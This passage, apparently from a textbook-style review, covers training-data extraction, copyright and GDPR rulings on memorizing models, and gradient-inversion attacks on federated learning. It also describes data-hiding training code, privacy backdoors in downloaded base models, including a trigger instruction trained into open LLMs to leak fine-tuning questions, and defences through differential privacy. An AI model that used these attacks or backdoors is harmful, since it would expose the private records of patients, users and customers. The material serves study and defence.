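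Cooper and colleagues tested a version of OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after that data ended. Given 50 tokens of each passage, the model reproduced the next ten tokens for 7.54% of the passages in the training data. The false-positive rate, estimated from the later passages, was 1.84%. Predictability alone could therefore explain about 24% of the apparent extractions ($1.84 / 7.54 \approx 0.24$).

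Testing for the usual 50-token continuation finds fewer cases of reproduced training text than testing for a shorter one, but nearly all of them are real. On the 50-token test, the model reproduced only 0.74% of the passages in its training data, and the false-positive rate was 0.04%. The only false positive was a supposedly new passage whose text turned out to have been in the training data.

Cooper and colleagues say Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning study is one of those that rely on short matches without a suitable comparison. They also criticise the opposite mistake of treating extraction as poor evidence of memorization. Some researchers argued for this view in 2025 because models can complete passages that had been removed from their training data. Cooper and colleagues reply that these experiments left near-duplicates in the data, so a model could still have memorized almost the same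 text.

### Memorized but out of reach

Cooper and colleagues compared books that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 with later books by the same authors, because a single book has no large population of controls to sample from. For *The Da Vinci Code*, the control was Dan Brown's 2025 novel *The Secret of Secrets*. They calculated the probability of every 50-token stretch of each book, given the 50 tokens before it. After removing any older text quoted in the later book, they used the highest probability in that book as a threshold. A stretch of the earlier book counted as memorized if its probability was above the threshold.

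The thresholds were between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$. They are this small because each one applies to a number that multiplies the probabilities of 50 tokens. A model reaches $10^{-21}$ by giving each correct token a probability of about 38% on average ($0.38^{50} \approx 10^{-21}$), which it could rarely do for 50 tokens of new prose. In Llama 3.1 70B, stretches above the threshold covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, while only one stretch of the thriller *Killer Instinct* passed.

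But nobody could extract most of that text by asking for it repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1 - (1-p)^n$. For $p = 10^{-21}$, reaching a 95% chance takes about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Within 100,000 attempts, an attacker could expect to get 12.3% of the book word for word, or 18.7% counting passages with small errors.

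Cooper and colleagues would therefore call text extractable only if it passes the comparison and an attacker could realistically obtain it. The first figure is less certain than the second because the threshold is based on one control book. A different novel by the same author might contain a more predictable stretch and raise the threshold. Even with a threshold 100,000 times higher, 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* remained above it, so the conclusion that the model memorized much of the book does not depend on the exact threshold.

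### Is a model a copy?

Copyright law gives an author control over copies, so it matters whether a model that has memorized a song contains a copy of it. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court ruled that it does. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics almost exactly in response to simple requests, and the court considered the output too long and complex to be a coincidence.

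Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* reports that the court ruled on 11 November 2025 that the model's output and the lyrics memorised in its parameters were both unauthorised copies, even though the parameters store the lyrics only as probabilities. European law allows some copying for text and data mining, but the court held that this exception covers analysis, not a lasting copy inside a model. It also held OpenAI, not the users who typed the requests, responsible for the output.

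OpenAI's main argument, as BananaIP's *When Chatbots Sing Songs AI Outputs and Copyright Liability* explains, was that a model produces only probabilities, and a separate step uses them to pick the words with some randomness. The court thought it enough to compare the output with the original. That seems right for these lyrics, because both sides accepted that the lyrics were in the training data, and a short question contains almost none of their words. Randomness is a poor defence when the model gives the right words such a high probability that they come out on request.

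The judgment was still under appeal in April 2026. According to Deutschlandfunk's *Rechtsstreit* (2026), OpenAI argues that the court misunderstood the technology and that models learn statistical relationships rather than keeping copies that anyone could simply retrieve.

The same court went further in July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must pay damages. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) explains that the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work in an altered and imperfect form. The court found infringement in the training, in the model, in offering the model to the public and in the music it produced.

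Courts elsewhere have reached different conclusions. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London found in November 2025 that the image generator Stable Diffusion is not an infringing copy because it does not store the pictures it was trained on. Liu and colleagues think the court might have decided otherwise if it had seen evidence of memorization. They also point out that if a model is itself a copy, a company that trains it in a country with permissive laws could still infringe copyright by distributing it elsewhere.

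In the United States, judges ruled in 2025 that Anthropic and Meta's use of books for training could be fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Ahmed and colleagues note that the authors who sued had not shown in either case that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. The researchers have since shown this for several famous books. Their finding doesn't settle the legal question, because American courts also consider whether the output harms the market for the original, and few readers would pay $120 for an imperfect copy of Harry Potter. Gemini's copy cost $2.44, less than most paperbacks, but was missing about a quarter of the book.

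The distinction between memorized and extractable text could matter in court. The Munich court treated the parameters as a copy, but it had proof that simple requests could produce the text. It is less clear how a court should treat the parts of *The Da Vinci Code* that Llama has memorized but that nobody could extract within the lifetime of the universe.

### When a model counts as personal data

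The General Data Protection Regulation doesn't apply to anonymous information, so developers would like their models to count as anonymous. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. To qualify, the likelihood of obtaining that data from the model must be insignificant, whether someone extracts it deliberately or gets it by accident through ordinary queries.

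Regulators are to judge this case by case, considering all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The opinion lists evidence that a developer could offer, including tests against membership inference, model inversion and the reproduction of training data. Running these attacks is therefore one way for a developer to show that it complies with the law. Text that would take $10^{21}$ attempts to extract by repeated sampling should pose little problem under this standard, unless someone finds a better method.

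A developer's tests can also miss methods that an attacker would think of. Nazare and colleagues took English web pages containing email addresses, phone numbers and Twitter handles, and translated the text leading up to each one into Italian, Spanish, French and German. Models completed some of the translated passages with the right details, although a search for a sample of the translations indicated that they had never been online. Models with a better command of several languages leaked more from the translations, relative to what they leaked in English. Paraphrasing the text sharply reduced the leaks, even in English, so an attacker who knew only the gist of the original page would learn much less. But a developer who tested the model only in English would underestimate the risk from an attacker with a faithful translation.

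## Developers who recover data they were never given

In the privacy attacks described so far, the developer held the training data and someone else tried to get at it. Sometimes the developer is the one who should not see the data. For example, a group of hospitals may want a shared model for reading scans but be unwilling to give their patients' records to the company that trains it.

### Training without collecting the data

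Federated learning offers a way to do this. A central server sends the current model to the participants, which may be a few hospitals or a very large number of phones. Each participant calculates a gradient on its own records and returns only the gradient. The server averages the gradients, adjusts the parameters and starts the next round:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{c}\sum_{j=1}^{c} G_j$$

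Here $\theta_t$ is the parameters in round $t$, $G_j$ is the gradient from participant $j$, $c$ is the number of participants, and $\eta$ is the step size. In a common variant, federated averaging, each participant takes several steps on its own data and then returns the updated parameters.

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, mention earlier uses of gradient sharing in medical research across several hospitals and in phone keyboards that predict the next word. Sharing gradients is supposed to let the data stay with their owners. But each participant calculates its gradient from its data, and the calculation can often be reversed, although Zhu, Liu and Han write that people long believed gradients were safe to share.

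### How a record ends up in an update

The film-review classifier is the simplest case. Its prediction for the sample review differed from the right answer by −0.30, so the gradient was −0.90, −0.60, −0.30, −0.90, 0 and −1.257 for the six weights, and −0.30 for the bias. Anyone who receives those seven numbers can divide the first six by the last to recover the review's features: 3, 2, 1, 3, 0 and 4.19.

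The same division works on the first layer of many neural networks. The layer consists of small classifiers called neurons, which often apply a rule called ReLU instead of the squashing function. ReLU leaves a positive score unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A record with a negative score at a neuron therefore adds nothing to that neuron's gradient.

Participants usually calculate one gradient for a whole batch of records, which mixes the records together. But if only one record in the batch activates a particular neuron, that neuron's part of the gradient comes from that record alone. For example, if a batch contains two records, and record A activates two neurons while record B activates only the second, the first neuron's part of the gradient comes only from record A.

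| | Weight gradient | Bias gradient | Weight gradient ÷ bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 (A only) | (0.6, 1.5) | 0.3 | (2, 5) |
| Neuron 2 (A and B) | (2.4, 1.5) | 0.7 | (3.4, 2.1) |
| Neuron 2 after subtracting A | (2.0, 0.5) | 0.5 | (4, 1) |

The first neuron gives record A exactly, but the second gives a mixture of the two records. The server has a copy of the whole model, so it can run record A through it and calculate A's contribution to the second neuron, which is (0.4, 1.0) for the weights and 0.2 for the bias. Subtracting that leaves only B's contribution, and the division then gives record B.

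Gradient inversion is the reconstruction of data from gradients or other updates. Researchers took several years to go from reconstructing single records to whole batches.

### Searching for data that give the same gradient

Zhu and colleagues did not use division. Their attacker starts with a random input $x'$ and a random label $y'$, calculates the gradient they would produce, and adjusts both until it matches the real gradient $G$:

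$$\min_{x',\,y'}\ \big\|\nabla_\theta\, l(x', y') - G\big\|^2$$

Recovering data from gradients uses the same calculus as evasion attacks. The search reproduced photographs of faces and objects almost exactly, with a few wrong pixels. It also used the gradient of the language model BERT to recover three sentences from a conference website almost word for word.

Zhu and colleagues tested the attack under favourable conditions. They used a standard image network but replaced ReLU with a smoother function, because the search involves calculating how the gradient itself changes. All the models had random weights, as at the start of training. The search took more steps for larger batches.

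The search is also slow and unreliable. In *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021) tried a later version on a small colour image, and one reconstruction took about an hour on a powerful graphics processor. Different batches can produce nearly the same gradient, and searches from different starting points can end in different pictures.

Zhu and colleagues found that setting more than 20% of the gradient's entries to zero stopped their attack. They tested this defence only against their own method. Judging by the history of defences for image classifiers, that is weak evidence that the defence would stop other attacks.

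### A server that alters the model

Boenisch and colleagues first measured how much a passive server, one that follows the rules and only studies the updates, could recover with the same division. With 1,000 neurons in the first layer and batches of 100, it recovered about 22% of ImageNet photographs, 26% of the small colour images in CIFAR-10, and 6% of handwritten digits. Each recovered record was the only one in its batch to activate a particular neuron.

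A dishonest server can make more neurons respond to exactly one training example, because it chooses the parameters it sends out. Boenisch and colleagues gave each neuron equal numbers of positive and negative weights, then shrank the positive ones, by 1% for ImageNet. Pixel values are never negative, so over a large picture this imbalance adds up and pushes most scores below zero. The share of active neurons that responded to exactly one photograph rose from 4.4% to 51.4%, and the server recovered 45.7% of the batch perfectly. For film reviews of 250 tokens, it recovered 65.4%.

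The change is hard for a participant to notice from the weights, because they are distributed almost as they would be after ordinary random initialization. The server can also send the altered model to one participant and the normal one to everybody else, so training continues as usual. Boenisch and colleagues had to change only a little code in TensorFlow Federated, a standard library for federated learning.

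The method needs a ReLU layer that receives the input more or less intact. Most image networks begin with convolutional layers, which the server must set to pass the picture through unchanged. That works for one training step, but if the participant takes several steps first, the convolutional layers change and the recovered pictures get much worse. Extra steps did no harm in networks without convolutional layers. The server recovered 58.4% of the images after one pass through the data and 62% after five, from participants who each held five batches of ten CIFAR-10 images.

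### Recovering nearly the whole batch

Until this year, attacks based on division mostly recovered only the records that a single neuron isolates. This limited them severely. A neuron in effect makes a straight cut through the data and responds to everything on one side, so it can isolate a record only if a straight cut separates that record from all the others, which is impossible for a record in the middle of the batch.

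Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, got past this limit by repeating the subtraction from the two-record example. Once the server removes the outermost records, it can isolate and remove the ones that are now outermost. The idea comes from a type of error-correcting code in which decoding one piece of a message makes other pieces readable.

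Subtracting a wrong record would corrupt every later step, so the server first checks which candidates are genuine. It runs each candidate through the model with every possible label and compares the resulting bias gradients with the ones it received. The gradients match when the candidate is a genuine record paired with its true label, and never when it is a mixture of several records.

A passive server with this method recovered 99.7% of ImageNet batches of 64 and 94.7% of batches of 128, on average, but only 17.5% of batches of 256. It recovered far fewer handwritten digits, 48.4% from batches of 64 and 1.7% from batches of 128. The cascade depends on a few neurons that hardly any record activates, and with digits there may be too few such neurons to keep it going.

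In one batch of 256, the server recovered and removed 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 records in successive rounds, 61 in total, before it could recover no more. The first records recovered were mostly unusual images, such as very dark ones. Unusual records were also the easiest to identify by membership inference, so the same people may be most exposed to both attacks.

A dishonest server can recover more records by adjusting the biases to get a suitable mix of neurons that respond to one record, a few or many. This method recovered 98% of ImageNet batches of 300 without any example data. When the server had one batch of similar data to prepare with, the method recovered more than 90% of batches of several hundred on many datasets.

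These experiments used a two-layer network with random weights and a single training step, and the server saw each participant's gradient separately. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave federated averaging and convolutional networks to future work. The random weights may matter less than the other conditions. When Boenisch and colleagues trained a network for 30 passes through the data, passive recovery rose slightly for colour images and more than tripled for digits.

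Checking candidate reconstructions matters for medical and financial records because a wrong row of blood pressures and ages may look just as plausible as a real one, whereas a person can see that a reconstructed photograph looks right. Domingo-Ferrer relied on this difficulty when he argued that reconstruction attacks are less worrying than they seem. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses it by using a dishonest server that gives many neurons the same weights but different biases. This cuts the data into parallel slices, and an algebraic test then shows whether a slice contains exactly one record. The server keeps cutting the other slices over several rounds. Domingo-Ferrer's objection therefore doesn't apply to a server that receives a participant's exact gradient.

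### Exact text from a language model's gradient

Text is harder to recover by gradual adjustment because no word lies halfway between two others. *DAGER* (2024) describes an attack that exploits this, since the attacker only has to test which tokens in a fixed vocabulary were in the batch.

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers whose length is the model's hidden size. The gradient of an early layer is a combination of the lists for all the tokens in the batch. If the hidden size were three and the batch held two tokens, the gradient would lie in the plane that contains their two lists. The list for any other token would almost certainly lie outside that plane. The attacker therefore checks every token in the vocabulary and keeps those whose lists lie in the plane. Carlini and colleagues used similar algebra to find the hidden sizes of OpenAI's models.

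This produces a set of tokens without their order within sentences. The attacker can work out the order from the second layer's gradient, because that layer's inputs also depend on the preceding words. The attacker builds each sentence one token at a time and drops any beginning that does not fit this gradient. For 32 sentences and GPT-2, the first test cut about 50,000 possible opening tokens to fewer than 300, and the second left only the correct 32.

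The test works only when the batch contains fewer tokens than the model's hidden size. With more tokens, the gradient excludes nothing. For GPT-2, whose hidden size is 768, the attack recovered practically all the words in batches of 32 film reviews but only 2.8% in batches of 64. Llama 2 7B has a hidden size of 4,096, and the attack recovered more than 98% of the words in batches of 128 sentences, though each batch took over two hours. Larger models can therefore leak more. BERT was better protected at larger batch sizes because each word's representation depends on the words both before and after it, so the attacker can't build sentences from left to right.

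The attack still worked when a participant took several training steps before sending its update. When a participant trained on 16 reviews ten times in small batches, the attacker recovered about 95% of the words. The attacker also recovered 94–95% in a test of a popular form of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added parameters.

A yes-or-no test for each token is sensitive to small numerical errors. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaced this test with a gradual search for token representations as close as possible to the right subspace. The new attack worked better on low-precision gradients and on models like BERT, and it recovered text despite modest added noise that had defeated the earlier attack. The attacker may not need to know how many records are in the batch. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*,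 found that image reconstruction often worked as well, and sometimes better, when the attacker somewhat overestimated the batch size.

### Secure aggregation

The server needs only the sum of the updates to train the model. Secure aggregation lets it calculate that sum without seeing any participant's update. Each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts.

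Suppose three hospitals have updates of 5, 2 and 8. The first and second share the number 40, the first and third share 13, and the second and third share 70.

| Hospital | Update | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 5 + 40 + 13 = 58 |
| Second | 2 | 2 − 40 + 70 = 32 |
| Third | 8 | 8 − 13 − 70 = −75 |
| Sum | 15 | 15 |

Each number sent reveals little about the update behind it, but the random numbers added to the updates cancel in the sum. *Differentially Private Secure Multi-Party Computation for Federated Learning in Financial Applications* (2020) describes a version in which the random numbers are at least a hundred million times as large as the range of the parameters they hide.

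This protects a participant only if the others don't work together. If the first two hospitals pool their updates, they can subtract 5 and 2 from the sum and learn that the third hospital's was 8. A dishonest server can do something similar because it usually chooses who takes part in each round. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack in which the server adds fake devices to expose one real participant, even when participants add noise. Pasquini and others had earlier found a way for the server to isolate one participant's update by sending different parameters to different participants.

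Against a passive server, secure aggregation helps mainly by making the batch bigger. If every participant takes one step on the same number of records, the average of their gradients equals the gradient of one batch containing all their records. Boenisch and colleagues found that averaging over 20 batches of 100 digits cut their altered model's recovery from 54% to 2%. The protection may be slight with a few participants and small batches. Ten participants with 12 images each produce the same average as one batch of 120, a size at which the cascade recovered nearly everything from ImageNet batches.

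### One participant reads the others' sentences

The sum also reaches people other than the server. Every participant receives the old model and the new one, and can work out the average gradient from the difference between them. In Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, a participant does this and then removes its own contribution:

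$$R = \frac{c\,G - G_{\text{own}}}{c-1}$$

where $G$ is the average gradient over all $c$ participants. The result, $R$, is the average gradient of everybody else. The attacker follows the rules throughout and needs no help from the server.

The attacker first identifies which tokens the others used. In some language models, the attacker can read these from the gradient of the table that turns tokens into numbers, because it has entries only for tokens that occurred in the text. The attacker then builds candidate sentences from these tokens, guided by the gradient of the last layer and by how probable each sentence is under the model. Next, the attacker calculates the gradient each candidate would have produced and checks whether it is present in $R$ at a consistent strength. Finally, the attacker subtracts the gradients of the confirmed sentences from $R$ and searches again.

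In one test with 128 film-review sentences from four participants, the first search recovered 51 sentences and later searches recovered another 49, all exactly. The sum contained about 2,000 tokens, far more than the model's hidden size of 768. Shrikanth and colleagues report a headline recovery rate of 80.2% of sentences for such large sums, which had up to four times as many tokens as the hidden size. Recovery was higher in some smaller tests.

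They compared their attack with the one in *DAGER* and two others, and none of those three recovered a single sentence exactly. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the *DAGER* attack when the batch is small, because that attack can't recover the last token of a sentence in this kind of training, and a sentence with only its last token wrong counts as a failure.

The attack works best on short text. It recovered everything from a small group when emails were cut off at 48 tokens or fewer, but at 96 tokens recovery fell sharply and a third of the sentences it accepted were wrong. It also recovers a smaller share as the total amount of text grows. It recovered roughly 40% of 512 very short sentences, and close to none of the text in the largest tests, which had up to 32 participants and 65,536 tokens.

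The full attack needs a model that runs the two halves of each layer in parallel rather than in sequence, as the open models Pythia and GPT-J do. Many language models are built differently. On GPT-2, a reduced version recovered only 15 of 96 sentences in the smallest tests. Smaller models meant for phones also tend to use one table for both input and output, which hides the list of tokens. The attack recovered nothing when the server used a different update rule that rescales each entry of the gradient, though Shrikanth and colleagues warn that an attack designed for that rule might succeed.

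Even so, the result weakens the case for relying on secure aggregation alone. The attack never uses an individual update, so hiding individual updates can't stop it. A passive server has the same sum and could presumably run the same search.

### How close the experiments are to real use

| Attack | Who carries it out | Model | Training steps before the update | Largest successful tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
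| Zhu and colleagues | Anyone who sees one participant's gradient | Smooth functions, random weights | One | Small batches |
| Boenisch and colleagues | Server that alters the model | ReLU layer that receives the input intact | One, or several for simple networks | About half of 100 records |
| *DAGER* | Passive server | Language model with a hidden size above the number of tokens | One or several | 128 sentences |
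| Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi | Passive server | Two layers, ReLU, random weights | One | 128 images |
| Shrikanth and colleagues | Another participant | Side-by-side design, separate input and output tables | One or several | Hundreds of short sentences |

All of these were simulations rather than attacks on a running service. A system for phones would usually be a poor target for the passive attacks, because it can have a very large number of devices, each of which may take part only once, and it can add up many updates before the server receives anything. The cascade doesn't yet work with federated averaging, which is among the most widely used procedures.

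Hospitals and banks that train a model together are closer to the conditions in the experiments. There are fewer of them, the same ones take part in every round, and a language model they fine-tune together could easily be large enough for the attack in *DAGER*. If they send their updates without secure aggregation, the server could run that attack with nothing more. For updates combined by secure aggregation, several of Shrikanth and colleagues' tests used four participants, which is a realistic number for a group of hospitals, but the short sentences in those tests are not much like medical records.

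Whether a server would alter the model depends more on its operator's trustworthiness than on technology. Participants could inspect the model they receive or check that everyone has received the same one, but Diana and colleagues assume that they do neither. Participants who trust the server this much rely on the operator's honesty for much of their protection, although federated learning was supposed to make such trust unnecessary.

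### Training code that hides data in the model

A developer doesn't need to see any updates if it can prepare the leak in advance. Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov described one way in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (2017). A company supplies training code, and a customer runs it on private data without letting the company watch. The customer then publishes the model or lets people query it. The code trains a working model, but it also hides some of the training data in it.

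The simplest method stores the data in the last digits of the parameters. Computers often store each parameter in 32 bits, and overwriting the 16 least significant bits changes its value by less than 1%. A model with a million parameters therefore has room for two million bytes, enough for almost 500 uncompressed grey photographs of 64 by 64 pixels. Someone with a copy of the model can recover the data by reading those bits.

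A second method adds a term to the loss that pushes the parameters to rise and fall with values in the data, such as the brightness of successive pixels. Programmers routinely add terms to the loss for legitimate reasons, so this one may not stand out. A third method records each bit of the data in the sign of a parameter.

The fourth method works when the company that supplied the training code can only query the model. The code generates extra training examples with meaningless inputs and labels that encode the secret data. The model memorizes these examples along with the real ones. The company knows how the code generated the inputs, so it can recreate them, submit them to the model and read the data from the predicted labels. With two classes, each label carries one bit, so a text of 1,000 characters would take about 8,000 queries.

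Song and colleagues tried these methods on photographs, faces and text. Each time, they could accurately extract part of the training data. The models remained about as accurate as ones trained normally, so a customer who tested only accuracy would find nothing wrong.

Someone who knows to look can find traces of each method. Replacing the lowest bits of every parameter with random ones destroys messages hidden by the first method and hardly affects the model. The second and third methods can give the parameters an unusual distribution, and the fourth requires the program to train on examples the customer never supplied. The best check is to read the code before running it, but customers often buy a training service because they lack the expertise to do this.

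### Base models that collect a customer's data

Customers now often download a model that somebody else has trained and fine-tune it on their own data with their own code. Feng and Tramèr showed in *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) that the downloaded parameters can already contain a backdoor designed to collect that data, rather than to make the model misbehave as other backdoors do.

The attacker sets up certain neurons so that each responds to very few inputs. When one of the customer's records activates such a neuron, the training step adds a multiple of that record to the neuron's weights, as in the two-record example. The same step also prevents later records from activating the neuron, so the stored record stays unaltered for the rest of fine-tuning.

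An attacker who gets the finished parameters, for instance because the customer publishes the model, can compare them with the original ones. Suppose the weights of one neuron have changed by (−0.06, −0.15) and its bias by −0.03. Dividing the weight changes by the bias change gives (2, 5), which is record A from the earlier example. In federated learning the attacker receives the gradient directly, but here they work from the change it made to the model's parameters.

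Feng and Tramèr built such traps into several kinds of model, including the transformer networks used for images and text, and reconstructed individual fine-tuning examples. A trap that works captures its record directly, so the attacker doesn't have to guess. But each trap holds only one record, so the number of traps limits how much the attacker can take. If two records activate the same trap in the same step, they come out as a mixture. A customer might notice neurons that respond once and then never again, though few would think to check.

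*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang et al., 2025) describes a version for chatbots that needs only queries. Before releasing an open model, its maker trains it to follow a special instruction to repeat a training question that begins with a given word. A customer later fine-tunes the model on private questions and answers and puts it online. The instruction still works, and the model now also repeats the customer's questions. The maker sends the instruction with many different opening words and collects the results.

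Zhang and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 fine-tuning questions word for word in a realistic setting, and up to 94.9% under more favourable conditions. Ordinary extraction usually recovers far less, because nobody has trained the model in advance to reproduce its training data.

They also tried to detect the backdoor by testing whether a model was suspiciously good at repeating its training questions, but an improved attack got past the test. As with any backdoor, this one is hard to detect for a customer who doesn't know the instruction that triggers it. As a precaution, a customer can fine-tune the model on a few invented questions and then try to make it repeat them, but this may fail if the maker chose a trigger that nobody would guess.

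No real case of any of these three attacks is publicly known, but that is weak reassurance because the theft could go unnoticed. The customer would still have the data, the model would still work, and the maker's queries could look like any other user's. The opportunity is common, because anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model on private data relies on its maker.

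## Differential privacy: a defence with a proof

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the result of training. The limit holds against every attack on the finished model, including those invented after a hospital has tested its model with every known one. It therefore restricts both membership inference and the extraction of training text. A certificate for an image classifier is similar in that it holds against every small change to a picture.

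### The definition

Take two training sets that are identical except that only one of them contains Anna's medical record. Training involves some randomness, so each set could produce many different models. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use the standard definition. A training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair of training sets $d$ and $d'$, in either order, and every set $S$ of possible results,

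$$\Pr[M(d) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(d') \in S] + \delta$$

$S$ can be any result that would interest an attacker, such as "the model is more than 95% confident about Anna's scan". Adding Anna's record can raise the probability of that result to at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its original value, plus $\delta$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, while $\delta$ allows for a small chance that the $e^{\varepsilon}$ limit fails. Abadi and colleagues prefer $\delta$ to be less than $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of records, because a method that published one record at random would expose each person with probability $1/N$.

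If $\delta$ is zero, seeing the model can raise an attacker's estimate of the odds that Anna's record was used, but only by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The table shows the highest probability the attacker could reach from each of two starting probabilities.

| $\varepsilon$ | $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Starting at 50% | Starting at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 0.7% |
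| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 13% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 75% |

These ceilings apply even if the attacker has the model's parameters and controls all the other records. But they cover only what the model reveals because Anna's record was used, not what an attacker can infer about her from patterns in other patients' records.

### Training with noise

Abadi and colleagues' method, usually called DP-SGD, changes gradient descent in two places. At each step, the program picks a random group of records and calculates a separate gradient for each record. It then caps the size of each gradient, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The sample film review's gradient had a size of 1.93, so if the cap $C$ is 1, the program divides every entry by 1.93. The first weight's entry goes from −0.90 to −0.465 and the bias entry from −0.30 to −0.155.

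Capping alone would not stop gradient inversion, because dividing −0.465 by −0.155 still gives 3, the number of positive words in the review. The program therefore adds up the capped gradients, adds noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma C$ to every entry, and divides by the number of records. With 600 records and $\sigma = 4$, the noise in each entry of the average is about 0.007, while one record can move the average by at most 0.0017, so the noise hides any single review. If most of the 600 reviews push a weight in the same direction, though, their combined effect is much larger than the noise, and the model still learns from it.

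Every step reveals a little more about the data, so the program also has to keep track of the total privacy loss. Abadi and colleagues found a way to calculate a tighter bound on this total, without changing the training, by taking account of the exact shape of the noise. In one example, each step used 1% of the records, with $\sigma = 4$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. After 100 passes through the data, the best earlier method gave an upper bound on $\varepsilon$ of 9.34, while the new one gave 1.26. After 400 passes, the bounds were 24.22 and 2.55.

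The noise lowers accuracy. On handwritten digits, Abadi and colleagues' model scored 98.3% without noise, 97% at $\varepsilon = 8$, 95% at 2 and 90% at 0.5. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from about 80% to 73% at $\varepsilon = 8$ and 67% at 2, even though part of the network had been trained on other images without noise. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites later CIFAR-10 results of 60% at an $\varepsilon$ of about 1 and just over 80% at about 8, compared with more than 99% for the best ordinary models. These results support Domingo-Ferrer's complaint that meaningful privacy settings can reduce accuracy by ten percentage points or more.

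### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, which has 1 billion parameters and was then the largest open language model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2 and a $\delta$ of at most $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$. Each of the 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 sequences of text. Large groups of sequences help because they spread the same noise over more records. In Google's announcement of the model, also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) recommend training a much smaller model on much larger groups than a developer would choose without differential privacy.

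The guarantee protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than each person. A sequence may hold several short documents or part of a long one. Sinha and McKenna explain that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model's answers will be much like those of a model that never trained on that sequence. If many sequences contain the fact, the model can generally provide it.

Google ran the 50-token memorization test on about a million passages from the training data. VaultGemma reproduced none of them, even when the test allowed errors in 10% of the text. Every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison had memorized a detectable amount.

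| Model | School science questions (ARC-E) | Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | General knowledge (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

Google says VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Noise may not account for the whole gap with Gemma 3, since VaultGemma uses the Gemma 2 design and Google also changed its training recipe for Gemma 3. VaultGemma falls furthest behind on general knowledge, where it scores less than a third as well as Gemma 3. This makes sense, because many of the answers probably appear in only a few training sequences.

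### A phone keyboard

Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, predicts the next word using small language models trained on users' phones by federated learning. The differential privacy guarantee covers everything that one user contributes, which is much stronger than protecting a single message. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, reported more than 30 such models in use, with $\varepsilon$ between 0.994 and 13.69 and $\delta$ at $10^{-10}$. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Synthetic and federated*, reported that by July 2025 every Gboard language model in use that was trained on users' data had a guarantee of this kind.

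The lowest $\varepsilon$ depended on having many users. For Portuguese in Brazil, more than 12,000 phones took part in each round, instead of the usual 6,500, and no phone could take part more than twice in 2,000 rounds. In Spain, where there were fewer users, Google's $\varepsilon$ was higher, at 3.42. The keyboard models performed about as well as the ones they replaced, or better, so the noise need not make a product worse when the task is simple and the data plentiful.

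Google's server adds the noise, so the guarantee protects users from people who have the finished model, but not from the server. Xu and Zhang reported in 2024 that Google also used secure aggregation for two of the models.

### Using attacks to check the proof

A proof applies to an algorithm on paper, and the program may implement that algorithm incorrectly. Privacy auditing uses membership inference to find such errors. Under differential privacy, the share of members that an attack correctly identifies can be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its false-alarm rate, plus $\delta$. An auditor runs the strongest attack available, measures both rates and calculates the smallest $\varepsilon$ consistent with them. If this value is higher than the one the developer claimed, the guarantee is false.

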